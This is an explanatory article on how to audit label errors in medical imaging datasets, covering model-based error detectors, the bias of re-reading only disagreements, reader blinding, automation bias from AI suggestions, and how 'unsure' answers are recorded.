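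If the team had re-read the 500 lowest-valued images instead, the share of errors among them would probably have been lower, even though the dataset's labels were the same. Guo measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. People have relabelled all 50,000 of its validation images, so the wrong labels are known for any subset a model selects. Guo kept only the photographs that image classifiers got wrong. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to the results.

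| Photographs selected | Share of all photographs | Wrong labels among them | Share of all wrong labels caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one classifier got wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

An auditor could therefore report an error rate of 28% or 61% for the same dataset, depending only on how strict the filter was. A strict filter saves readers' time because most of the labels they check are wrong, but it misses most of the errors.

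Even the 20% from the random set is an estimate for the 2,000 images, not for ChestX-ray14 as a whole. Those images had ten times the usual share of pneumonia labels, and Tang and colleagues warn that their rates may not represent the whole dataset. Pneumonia labels were wrong more often than the others, so the rate for ChestX-ray14 may be somewhat lower. A random set of 100 with only five pneumonia labels is too small to estimate the difference.

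### Other ways of choosing suspects

Most detection methods are simpler than data Shapley. They train a model on the dataset and flag labels to which the model assigns a low probability. These methods can miss wrong labels because a neural network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, and then predict them with confidence.

In *Improving medical annotation quality to decrease labeling burden using stratified noisy cross-validation*, Hsu, Phene and colleagues split the data into halves and trained a model on each, so that a model could score labels it had never seen. "Stratified" refers to an adjustment for rare labels. They applied the method to photographs of the retina that people had graded for the risk of glaucoma, an eye disease. A glaucoma specialist relabelled 1,277 photographs whose labels had low quality scores, and agreed with the model's label over the original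 more than 85% of the time. Because only one specialist relabelled the photographs, and the researchers describe the task as nuanced, some of these cases may be differences of opinion between doctors rather than clear mistakes.

Bernhardt and colleagues designed their method, active label cleaning, around the cost of readers' time. Some wrong labels are obvious, and two new readings are enough to outvote them. Others belong to ambiguous images that may need many readings before a majority forms. The method ranks images so that the obvious errors come first:

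$$\Phi = \text{cross-entropy} - \text{entropy}$$

For an image with one recorded label, the cross-entropy is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to that label. It is large when $q$ is small. The entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability across the possible labels. Suppose that an X-ray is labelled "no pneumonia" and the model puts the probability of pneumonia at 95%. The cross-entropy is 3.00 and the entropy is 0.20, so the score is 2.80. If the model puts the probability at 60%, the score is 0.92 − 0.67, or about 0.24, and the image ranks much lower. Readers work through the ranked list, adding labels to each image until one label has a majority. The program then re-ranks the remaining images, and the process repeats until the budget runs out.

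With only two possible labels, however, both terms depend on the same probability, and subtracting the entropy never changes the order of the images whose labels have a low probability under the model. This may be why the entropy term made less difference on chest X-rays, where the team left it out of the simulation. The term matters more when there are many classes and the model may assign similar probabilities to several of them.

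The team tested the method in a simulation that drew new labels from existing ones instead of asking radiologists for more. It used the chest X-rays from the pneumonia competition, with the radiologists' labels as the reference and some artificial errors added to the original labels. When a standard model selected the images, the labels reached 90% correct with a third of the re-readings that random selection needed. On a set of everyday photographs, random selection needed 2.5 times as many re-readings as the standard model, and up to four times as many as better models. About 87% of the X-ray labels were correct at the start, so the threefold reduction applies to an improvement of only about three percentage points.

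Detectors from 2026 use other signals. In *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026) studied images from a camera that the patient swallows. They tracked the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits each label, and used statistics to sort the images into correct, difficult and probably mislabelled. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026) also tracked the loss, over eight rounds of training. The loss usually falls steadily for a correct label, but may stay high or fluctuate for a wrong one. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) instead used the features that the neural network computes just before its final prediction. They flagged an image if its features were more than twice as likely under the other label.

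Rädsch, Eckhardt and colleagues built an earlier detector, described in *What Your Radiologist Might be Missing*, to search CheXpert for enlarged hearts that the reports had not mentioned. They trained a model only on scans whose reports did mention heart size, then applied it to scans with a blank label. They kept a scan if the model classified it as positive with high confidence and the patient's label had changed within a year.

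| Study | What was flagged | How errors were established | Share of flagged labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | Three radiologists | 65 of 100 |
| Hsu and colleagues | Eye photographs, glaucoma risk | One specialist | Over 85% of 1,277 |
| Werner and colleagues | Capsule images, any abnormality | Three gastroenterologists | 78 of 100 |
| Rädsch and colleagues | Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | One radiologist | 17 of 30 |
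| Zhang and colleagues | Eye photographs, diabetic eye disease | Errors planted by the researchers | 488 of 980 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | Four small medical datasets | Errors planted by the researchers | 29% to 96% |

Readers cannot rank the methods by these percentages, because the teams checked different parts of their lists. Werner and colleagues changed 31,650 labels but had three doctors check only 100 images, drawn from the 500 most suspect, so the 78% applies to the top of the list. They chose 70 images labelled normal and 30 labelled abnormal for this check. The doctors overturned 49 of the 70 and 29 of the 30, so a different mix would have given a different percentage. All three doctors were co-authors, and two had helped create the dataset.

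Rädsch and colleagues report that 7.4% of the blank labels were potentially incorrect, which is the share their method flagged (1,265 of 17,055 scans). The radiologist rated 30 of the flagged scans mixed with 20 others, without knowing which were which, and was fairly sure of an enlarged heart in 17 of these 30. If that proportion held for all the flagged scans, about 4% of the blank labels would be confirmed errors. The confirmed share may be lower, since ten of the 30 were the method's most confident cases. The estimate also leaves out any enlarged hearts among the scans that the method did not flag.

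Planting errors also lets researchers count the ones a detector misses. Zhang and colleagues reversed 648 of 10,788 labels and found 75% of the reversed labels, but also flagged 492 correct ones. The missed errors included eye photographs with very small signs of disease and healthy eyes photographed through a stained lens. Chaudhry and colleagues compared their detector with confident learning, a popular method that flags labels using the model's predicted probabilities. In one set of tests on chest X-rays, their detector found 85% of the planted errors and confident learning found 42%, but confident learning was right more often when it flagged a label (94% against 84%). On a small set of breast images, confident learning found none of the errors and the new detector found only 7%.

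Deliberately added errors are probably easier to find than real ones. Chaudhry and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors were unrelated to what the images showed, whereas real errors are often related to it, as with the chest drains in ChestX-ray14. Bernhardt and colleagues tested both types of error on everyday photographs with 40% of the labels wrong. Of the images their method selected, 97.5% were mislabelled when the errors were random and 86.8% when the errors depended on the image. They acknowledge that a model may learn a consistent error and never flag it.

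### The flaw in re-reading only disagreements

Errors that a model shares with the dataset can also distort measurements of either one when researchers use a model-selected sample. To save work, researchers might re-read only the images on which the model and the dataset label disagree, correct those labels, and assume that the rest are right. They would then miss the images on which the model and the label agree but are both wrong, and would count both as correct.

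In a made-up example, a dataset has 1,000 images, each with a yes-or-no label. The label is wrong on 100 images, the model is wrong on 100, and 60 images are in both groups.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Label wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are wrongly labelled, and radiologists re-read only the images where a model disagrees with the label. If there are only two possible answers, a model and a label that are both wrong must agree, so the radiologists never see those images. If the model is wrong on 60 of the mislabelled images and on 40 of the correctly labelled ones, there are 80 disagreements to re-read, and only 40 of them are wrong labels. Even if the radiologists make no mistakes, the audit puts the error rate at 4% when it is really 10%.

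The same oversight inflates the model's measured accuracy. Before the audit, the model agreed with 920 of the labels, so its measured accuracy was 92%. Afterwards it also agrees with the 40 corrected labels, which raises the figure to 96%. The audit has improved the labels but moved the measured accuracy further from the true value of 90%. Re-reading only disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the measured accuracy can only stay the same or go up.

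This matters more when the model and the labels share more errors. If their errors were unrelated, only about 10 would coincide. The readers would then see 180 disagreements and find 90 of the 100 wrong labels, and the model's measured accuracy would be 91%, close to its true accuracy. But a model trained on text-mined labels tends to reproduce their systematic mistakes, so the shortcut is least reliable for datasets labelled this way, which are the ones that most need an audit.

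Researchers who evaluate laboratory tests have known for decades about the bias in discrepant analysis, also called discrepant resolution. In this practice, a third test decides when a new test and an imperfect comparison test disagree. A systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, reports that the practice is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration devotes an appendix to the problem in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, and singled out the practice when it announced the guidance in 2007.

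*Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay* compares a new test for a bacterium that causes pneumonia with another test. The two tests disagreed on 3 of 58 samples. After a third test on those three samples, the new test's measured sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. Those may be the true values, but retesting only the disagreements could not reveal any sample that both original tests got wrong.

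The practice continues in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, published in October 2026. Its researchers investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that the test's agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* was more careful. Its researchers also investigated discrepant results and published their findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

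A better remedy is to re-read some of the agreements as well. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits this idea to Meier, who in 1998 suggested applying the third test to a random sample of the cases on which the first two agree. The paper adds a method for calculating sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals from the results. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues say more research is needed on whether such designs remove enough of the bias. One reason for caution is that the third test can also be wrong, as can the readers in an audit.

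In the invented example, the readers would re-read all 80 disagreements and a random quarter (230) of the 920 agreements. They should find about 15 wrong labels among the 230. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 60 wrong labels in all the agreements, and adding the 40 from the disagreements gives 100, the correct total. The model's estimated errors are 40 in the disagreements and 60 in the agreements, so its estimated accuracy is 90%.

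With 15 errors in the random part, the 95% confidence interval for the dataset's error rate would run from about 8% to 13%. A simple random sample of 310 images would take the same number of readings and be about as precise, but the readers would find and correct only about 31 wrong labels instead of 55.

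## Blinding: what the readers are not told

What readers know about an image before they look at it can change what they report. In a 2026 experiment, ten breast-screening specialists detected a median of 71% of a group of cancers when they read the mammograms without software, and 39% when they read them with software that had failed to mark those cancers. Auditors guard against such effects by blinding the readers. They can withhold the dataset label, a model's score, the other readers' answers, the patient's history and report, and how the images were chosen. Each choice can raise or lower the error rate that the audit finds.

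### Five things an auditor can hide

Readers who see that an image is labelled "pneumonia" will look for pneumonia and may accept a faint shadow they would otherwise have passed over, which makes the measured error rate too low. Readers who know that the researchers distrust the labels may instead reject labels they would have given themselves. Hiding the dataset label prevents both biases, but a reader with no label to check has to either search for every finding on a list, which takes longer, or answer a fixed question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" Readers who are not shown a label also overlook findings, and each oversight then appears in the audit as a label error. Even when the labels are hidden, readers will soon guess them if every image in a batch has a positive label for effusion, so the batch needs some images with negative labels.

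Readers who see a model's score tend to agree with the model, and the effect on the measured error rate depends on what the score means. If a high score marks a label as suspect, readers will tend to reject the label, which inflates both the error rate and the apparent skill of the detector. If the score is a prediction from a model trained on the same text-mined labels, the model will often repeat the labels' mistakes, and readers who follow it will miss them. Hiding the score is easy, but readers then lose any help the model could give. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it.

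If readers can see a colleague's answer, some will repeat it. The estimated error rate then moves towards the one the first reader's answers alone would give, so the direction of the bias is unpredictable. Agreement between the readers will look better than it is, and three matching answers will be weaker evidence than if the readers had answered separately. However, readers who are kept apart can't point out a small nodule that a colleague has missed until all the readings are in.

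Software extracted the dataset label from the written report, and readers who see that report will tend to repeat its findings. They will catch labels that are wrong because the software misread the report, but they will catch fewer of the findings that the report left out, so the measured error rate will be lower. Giving readers the clinical history also moves their answers closer to the label, because the reporting radiologist usually knew it too. Without the history, however, readers will reject some correct diagnoses. Some of the history is visible on the image anyway. For example, an infusion port under the skin often means cancer treatment.

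Readers who know that an algorithm picked the images because their labels looked wrong will expect errors, and will probably find more of them. Telling readers how common a disease is in the sample can similarly sway their judgement of doubtful images. An auditor can disguise the selection by mixing suspect images with ordinary ones, as Rädsch and colleagues did. The ordinary images take up readers' time but also provide a comparison group.

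### Blinded readers are not always independent

Blinding means withholding facts about particular images from the readers. Independence is separate, and depends on who the readers are and whether they helped build the dataset or design the study. The readers in the data Shapley study, for example, were blinded but were also co-authors.

The same is true of two audits that showed readers the labels. Rafferty and colleagues, who ran an audit in Edinburgh, thank both of their radiologists for helping to design the experiment, and one is also a co-author. REVEAL-CXR, the benchmark described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had 17 readers, whose initials match names in the paper's author list.

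Readers can be influenced by their expectations without being dishonest. Someone who has spent months thinking about how software misreads "no pneumonia" will check a pneumonia label with that in mind, even if blinded to other information about the image. Doctors who helped to write a dataset's definitions may also find fewer errors, because they will apply the same definitions when they check it and accept labels that an outsider might dispute. Outsiders have fewer expectations, but they need time to learn what the labels are supposed to mean, and if they misunderstand the labels, their mistakes will look like label errors.

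The word "independent" can mislead. In REVEAL-CXR, three radiologists "independently reviewed" each study, meaning they could not see one another's answers. Rafferty and colleagues also describe their readers' judgements as independent, although the readers could see the label they were judging.

### Experiments with displayed suggestions

Studies of how a displayed suggestion affects expert readers have mostly used AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias, the tendency to favour suggestions from an automated system, in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The researchers showed a suggested grade next to each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

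According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), RSNA's press release about the study, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade in almost 80% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct, and in less than 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy in the very experienced group of only five fell from 82% to 45.5%. The experiment did not include readings without AI for comparison, a limitation reported in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have made some of these mistakes anyway.

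The 2026 mammography study, *Automation bias in action*, did include unaided reading. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that outlined suspicious regions. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers the tool had missed and 14 cases where it had raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results.

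| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity when the AI missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Median specificity when the AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |

The second row shows that readers recalled fewer healthy women for further tests after a false alarm, which suggests that they did not simply follow the software. The researchers think that readers can examine a false prompt and dismiss it, whereas a missing prompt gives them nothing to examine. The order of the rounds may also explain part of both results. Every reader did the unaided round first, so if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen even if the AI had no influence.

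The eye-tracking data fit the researchers' account, but the differences are small. On cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, and the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, ran a similar before-and-after test with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures of stained tissue, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was very accurate on about half of the pictures and made substantial errors on the others.

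The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that line. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. That rate is out of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was on the right side of the line and could not have caused this kind of error, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who repeat a visual estimate rarely give the same number, and no group repeated the task unaided.

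The AI's advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a limit of ten seconds per picture. Even so, experts who crossed the 25% line to side with the AI were more often wrong than right. An audit that turns readings into yes-or-no labels could have the same problem, with advice making the readings more accurate on average even though most of the labels changed to match it are wrong.

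The pathologists' final estimates partly followed the AI. For a given first estimate, an AI prediction that was ten points higher went with a final estimate about 4.4 points higher (4.8 under time pressure and 4.1 without it). There were 19 harmful changes in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI's advice.

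### Showing the suggestion before or after the reading

An AI's suggestion influences readers less if they record their own answer first. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

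Chance differences between the two small groups could explain that result, but the design allowed a sharper test. The AI gave every finding a confidence score, and a red flag appeared once the score reached 60%. Findings just below and just above 60% should be about equally visible on the image, so if radiologists report those just above it much more often, the flag is probably the reason.

| AI confidence | Flag | Reported, AI shown with the image | Reported, AI shown afterwards |
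|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Fogliato and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the scores and estimated the jump at 24 percentage points when the AI's output came with the image and 11 when it came afterwards. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output seldom changed their answers. They revised 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of the answers that had conflicted with the AI's.

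Early advice made readers more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers checked this on findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least. With correct advice, accuracy was 96% in the group that saw it at once and 94% in the other. With wrong advice, accuracy was 62% and 66%. Readers who saw the advice at once also agreed more with one another (kappa 0.55 against 0.49), but their overall accuracy was almost the same (91% against 90%). Showing all readers the same suggestion can therefore raise their agreement without making them noticeably more accurate.

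### From AI advice to dataset labels

All four experiments showed readers AI advice rather than dataset labels. Labels probably influence readers in the same direction, but the size of the effect may well differ. The mammography readers were using a tool that was supposed to help them, and Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which would have encouraged trust. Readers in an audit know that they are checking the labels, so they should be more sceptical. They are also often senior, and in both the 2023 mammography study and the pathology study, the advice influenced experienced readers less, though it still had some effect.

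Other features of an audit could strengthen the effect. A reader asked "Do you agree with this label?" can agree with one click, whereas the pathologists had to produce their own number. A dataset label also comes from the report of a doctor who examined the patient's images, so a reader who knows this has a sensible reason to defer to it.

In the veterinary study, seeing a flag early seemed to influence radiologists most on the findings where the researchers expected most disagreement. Radiologists who saw the flag at once reported these findings 73% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it later. For the other findings, the gap was almost zero. If dataset labels work in the same way, readers who see them would miss few blatant errors, such as a pneumonia label on a clear lung, but more of the errors in vague categories such as infiltration.

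When readers can see the existing labels, their tendencies to accept and to distrust those labels can also offset each other in the measured error rate. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. The readers accept a quarter of the wrong labels, so they detect 150 errors. Because they expect mistakes, they also reject 5% of the 800 correct labels, which adds 40 false detections. The measured error rate is 19%, close to the true 20%, but the corrected dataset still contains 50 of the original errors and has 40 new ones.

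Researchers could directly measure the effect of showing readers the dataset label by dividing the images at random between readers who see it and readers who do not, then taking the difference between the two error rates.

### The Edinburgh audit

Two radiologists from the Scottish health service checked labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert for Rafferty and colleagues. For each dataset they judged 120 images, 20 from each of six classes. They marked each dataset label "agree" or "disagree" and, if they disagreed, proposed another. The table shows how many of the 20 labels in each class they accepted. It omits the first reader's results for CheXpert because the published class figures add up to 58 agreements, but the paper's text implies 59.

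| Dataset label | MIMIC-CXR, reader 1 | MIMIC-CXR, reader 2 | CheXpert, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Cardiomegaly | 16 | 19 | 13 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Pneumonia | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Pneumothorax | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Lung cancer | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Total of 120 | 62 (52%) | 71 (59%) | 60 (50%) |

If seeing a label makes radiologists more likely to agree with it, agreement of 50% to 59% seems surprisingly low. One reason is that many of the labels were plainly wrong, and a mild inclination to agree would not be enough to make a radiologist accept them. For example, one image was labelled as pneumonia although its report said there was none, and both radiologists found nothing abnormal.

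The mix of classes lowered the agreement figure further. Rare and troublesome labels had the same weight as common ones, as in Oakden-Rayner's sample. In the set of MIMIC-CXR images the researchers had prepared for their other experiments, 45% of the labels were "no finding" and 4% were "lung cancer". Weighting the classes by their frequency in that set, a calculation that is not in the paper, raises agreement to about 69% for the first reader and 73% for the second. For the second reader on CheXpert, it rises from 50% to 57%. These figures are rough. Agreement on 8 of the 20 images in a class (40%) has a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%, and the researchers had already reduced the number of images from common classes in the set.

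The lung cancer class may not have matched the original labels. The CheXpert software, which labelled both datasets, has no category for lung cancer. Its nearest label is "lung lesion", which also covers harmless nodules. Rafferty and colleagues used one set of six labels for four datasets. If they counted lesions as cancers, their radiologists were right to object, but the error was in converting the label, not in the original label. The researchers suggest that the software confused cancers with other masses and with lesions that had already been treated.

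The answer format also mattered, because a radiologist who could not tell whether a finding was present had no "unsure" option. In most of the cases where the two readers disagreed, one accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding. Rafferty and colleagues attribute these disagreements to image quality and acknowledge that the two-option format could not record uncertainty.

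Some disagreements were probably counted against correct labels. One image labelled "effusion" showed a patient with broken ribs, and the report described a small effusion on the same side. One radiologist accepted the label, and the other found no abnormality. The radiologist who wrote the report had a side view as well as the front view, and knew something of the patient's history.

The written reports mostly supported the radiologists, but Rafferty and colleagues looked up only the reports for images on which at least one reader had rejected the label. This check could confirm rejections but, as in discrepant analysis, it could not find wrong labels that no reader had rejected. Showing readers the label would be most likely to hide errors of this kind.

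### REVEAL-CXR: judging a whole list

In REVEAL-CXR, radiologists saw several labels at once. The researchers started with 13,735 chest X-ray studies and their reports. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller language model matched them to 12 labels. The researchers then picked 1,000 studies, of which about 30% had one label, 30% had two, and 40% had three or more.

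The readers were seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries, with 2 to 26 years of experience. Three of them judged each study, and no reader could judge more than 300, so that a few people would not dominate. They saw the images and the suggested labels, but not the report or one another's answers. The report was only partly hidden, though, because the labels summarised it.

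The radiologists chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree" for each study's whole list of labels. At least two of the three chose "agree all" for only 381 of the 1,000 studies. Long lists account for some of the other 619. If radiologists judged each label independently and accepted it 80% of the time, they would accept only 51% of lists with three labels. Length alone doesn't explain the result, though, because with the mix of list lengths in this sample, they would still accept about 63% of the lists at that rate. The acceptance rate per label would have to be about 61% to produce the observed 38%.

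That calculation assumes that every objection was to a displayed label. Radiologists could also object because a finding was missing from the list, even if every displayed label was correct. The instructions also raised the count of disagreements, because radiologists were supposed to choose "agree mostly" when the labels were plausible but a finding was subtle or open to interpretation.

Conflicting definitions may also have contributed. The project's written definition of airspace opacity requires the air sacs to be full of fluid, pus, blood or cells, but the instructions to the second language model listed atelectasis, or partial lung collapse, as an example. A radiologist who followed the written definition would reject the label on an image that showed only atelectasis. Airspace opacity was by far the most common label, so even occasional conflicts would have affected many lists.

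A vote on a whole list also does not show which label the radiologist objected to. The platform had a comment box for this, but comments were optional, and many radiologists left none. GPT-4o turned the comments into revised lists, and the team established a majority list for 681 of the 1,000 studies. For the remaining 319, the audit shows that readers were dissatisfied but not what the labels should have been.

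### Is it worth showing the label?

The REVEAL-CXR paper argues that radiologists can check suggested labels faster than they can label from scratch, and that suggestions taken from the report reduce omissions. Both claims are plausible. Clicking "agree" takes less effort than going through 12 findings one by one, and a reader who sees "lung nodule" on the list may look again and find a faint one. But the team did not time the radiologists or compare their work with labelling from scratch.

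The experiments with AI advice give little support to the claim about speed. The veterinary radiologists took a median of 152 seconds per image when they saw the AI's output immediately and 139 when they answered first, a difference that could easily be chance. In the 2025 mammography study, which had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, reading took about 30 seconds with or without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In the 2026 study, cases with four or more prompts took 34 seconds, compared with 25 for cases with none. But none of these readers was simply approving a list, so the saving could be larger in an audit.

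The list of suggestions reminds readers of what the original report mentioned, so they may overlook fewer of those findings. If it works like the prompts in the 2026 study, it may also make them search less carefully for anything else. Reports leave out many findings, and readers could then miss these too.

The REVEAL-CXR team also argues that using a language model should not reduce accuracy, because three radiologists check each study. Three checks give less protection when all three readers see the same suggestion. As an invented example, suppose each reader would give the same wrong label 20% of the time without a suggestion. If their errors are independent, a majority will make the mistake about 10% of the time. If the displayed label raises each reader's rate to 40%, a majority will make it about 35% of the time. A majority vote can therefore magnify a moderate bias.

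How much this matters depends on the purpose of the review. The REVEAL-CXR team wanted a test set with reliable labels, not an error rate, so they discarded every list that did not get at least two "agree all" votes and chose their final 200 studies from the 381 that passed. Discarding doubtful lists removes many errors, and losing some correct ones does no harm. The remaining errors are those that at least two radiologists accepted when they could see the label. The same method is much weaker for estimating how often a dataset's labels are wrong, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections both change the estimate.

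An auditor can get most of the benefit of displaying the dataset label by showing it only after the reader has answered. The reader examines the image and records an answer, which the software locks. The reader then sees the label and can enter a revision. The first answers give a blinded error rate, and the revisions show which differences were oversights. In the veterinary study, this order took no longer than showing the AI's output immediately, but the radiologists were reluctant to change their minds, which suggests that some oversights would remain uncorrected.

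When researchers have to show readers the label from the start, they can still measure how readily readers agree with it. They could put false labels on some images whose correct labels experts have already settled, mix these with the rest, and count how many of the false labels readers accept. If readers accept 8 of 40, they probably also miss at least a fifth of the real errors, since real errors tend to be harder to spot than planted ones.

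## Letting readers say they are unsure

The two Edinburgh radiologists had to accept or reject every label, even when they could not make out the finding. Other audits let readers answer "unsure", and the researchers must then decide how to count the images left unsettled. In the data Shapley study, the share of wrong labels among the low-valued images ranges from 65% to 81% depending on that decision alone.

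### Four things that "unsure" can mean

A reader may simply lack confidence. For *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, specialist paediatricians reading children's X-rays chose "uncertain tuberculosis" when they did not feel able to say yes or no. A more experienced reader might have given some of these images a definite label at once.

In other cases, no reader can answer the question from the image. It may be blurred or badly positioned, so the paediatricians first judged whether each X-ray was technically acceptable. A sharp image can also lack the necessary information. *PadChest* (2019), which describes a large dataset with Spanish reports, separates findings on the X-ray from differential diagnoses, which are the diseases that might explain those findings. It does this because a differential diagnosis depends on context that is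 not in the image.

A reader can also be certain that a disease is borderline. For example, everyone may agree that a heart is very slightly enlarged. In *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015) compared four imaging techniques for glaucoma and kept "borderline" results in a separate category from indeterminate or missing ones.

A panel can also be split when none of its members is unsure. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that a majority vote hides this split, because an image with two votes out of three gets the same label as one with three out of three.

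Vote counts alone can't separate these causes. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes annotation uncertainty, which comes from fallible readers and clumsy tools, from inherent uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the image. Both appear in the data as disagreement. More readers or better training reduce annotation uncertainty but generally not inherent uncertainty. Disagreement among three readers in an audit is therefore no basis for concluding that an image is probably ambiguous, but disagreement among very many readers can be. In a collection of everyday photographs with about 50 labels each, Stutz and colleagues found 178 on which people still tended to disagree, and concluded that these were probably ambiguous.

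Readers may disagree about which images are unreadable. In *Chest radiograph reading panel performance in a Bangladesh pneumococcal vaccine effectiveness study*, the panel finally classified 1.1% of 9,723 children's X-rays as uninterpretable. For about 2% of the images, the two doctors who first read them disagreed about whether they were interpretable.

### Answer formats

| Format | Example | What a doubtful reader does | What the answer does not record |
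|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Edinburgh audit | Guesses | That there was any doubt |
| Yes, no or unsure | Data Shapley study | Answers "unsure" | Which way the reader leaned |
| Present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely, absent | CheXpert's test set | Picks the likelier side | Why the reader was in doubt |
| Grades of severity | Knee study described below | May pick a middle grade | Whether the disease was mild or the reader unsure |

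When readers must choose between two labels, a guess looks the same as a confident answer. Suppose three readers have no idea whether an image shows pneumonia and each tosses a coin. They will be unanimous a quarter of the time, and their majority will contradict the dataset label half the time. If 10 of 100 images are like this, guessing alone produces about five apparent label errors, however good the labels are. Radiologists' guesses are usually better than coin tosses, though, and recording only "unsure" discards whatever information their guesses contain.

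The four levels in CheXpert record some of a radiologist's uncertainty. Irvin and colleagues had each radiologist rate every finding as present, uncertain likely, uncertain unlikely or absent. They counted the first two levels as positive and the last two as negative, then took the majority vote. A hesitant answer therefore counted as much as a confident one, which can decide the result. The two panels below are invented examples. The last column scores the four levels as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and counts a finding as positive if the average is above one half.

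| Five readers' answers | Merged, then majority vote | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Three "uncertain likely", two "absent" | Positive | 0.40, negative |
| Three "uncertain unlikely", two "present" | Negative | 0.60, positive |

On the first panel, the finding gets a positive label although nobody was sure it was there. Averaging the scores is not necessarily better, because the scores are also arbitrary. If researchers publish all four levels, others can try both methods, which is impossible with only the merged label. Lionetti and colleagues urge dataset makers to release the individual readings for this reason.

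The software-generated "uncertain" labels in CheXpert's training set are different, because they record doubt in the wording of a report. Irvin and colleagues' 2019 experiments with them still show why it matters which way a doubt leans, since "uncertain" seems to have meant "probably present" for atelectasis and "probably absent" for consolidation. A model that learned to treat every uncertain atelectasis label as positive had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 when it treated them all as negative. For consolidation, treating them as negative gave the higher AUC (0.932 against 0.899), although that difference could be chance. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" mostly thought it likely. Where a report offered "atelectasis versus consolidation", the panel that read the images often decided on atelectasis alone.

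### The votes in the data Shapley study

The supplement to the paper by Tang and colleagues gives the three radiologists' votes on each set of images.

| Votes | 100 random | 100 lowest values | 100 highest values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for pneumonia | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Three for no pneumonia | 64 | 18 | 7 |
| Two for pneumonia | 13 | 42 | 41 |
| Two for no pneumonia | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Two for unsure | 1 | 6 | 7 |
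| One for each answer | 4 | 10 | 6 |
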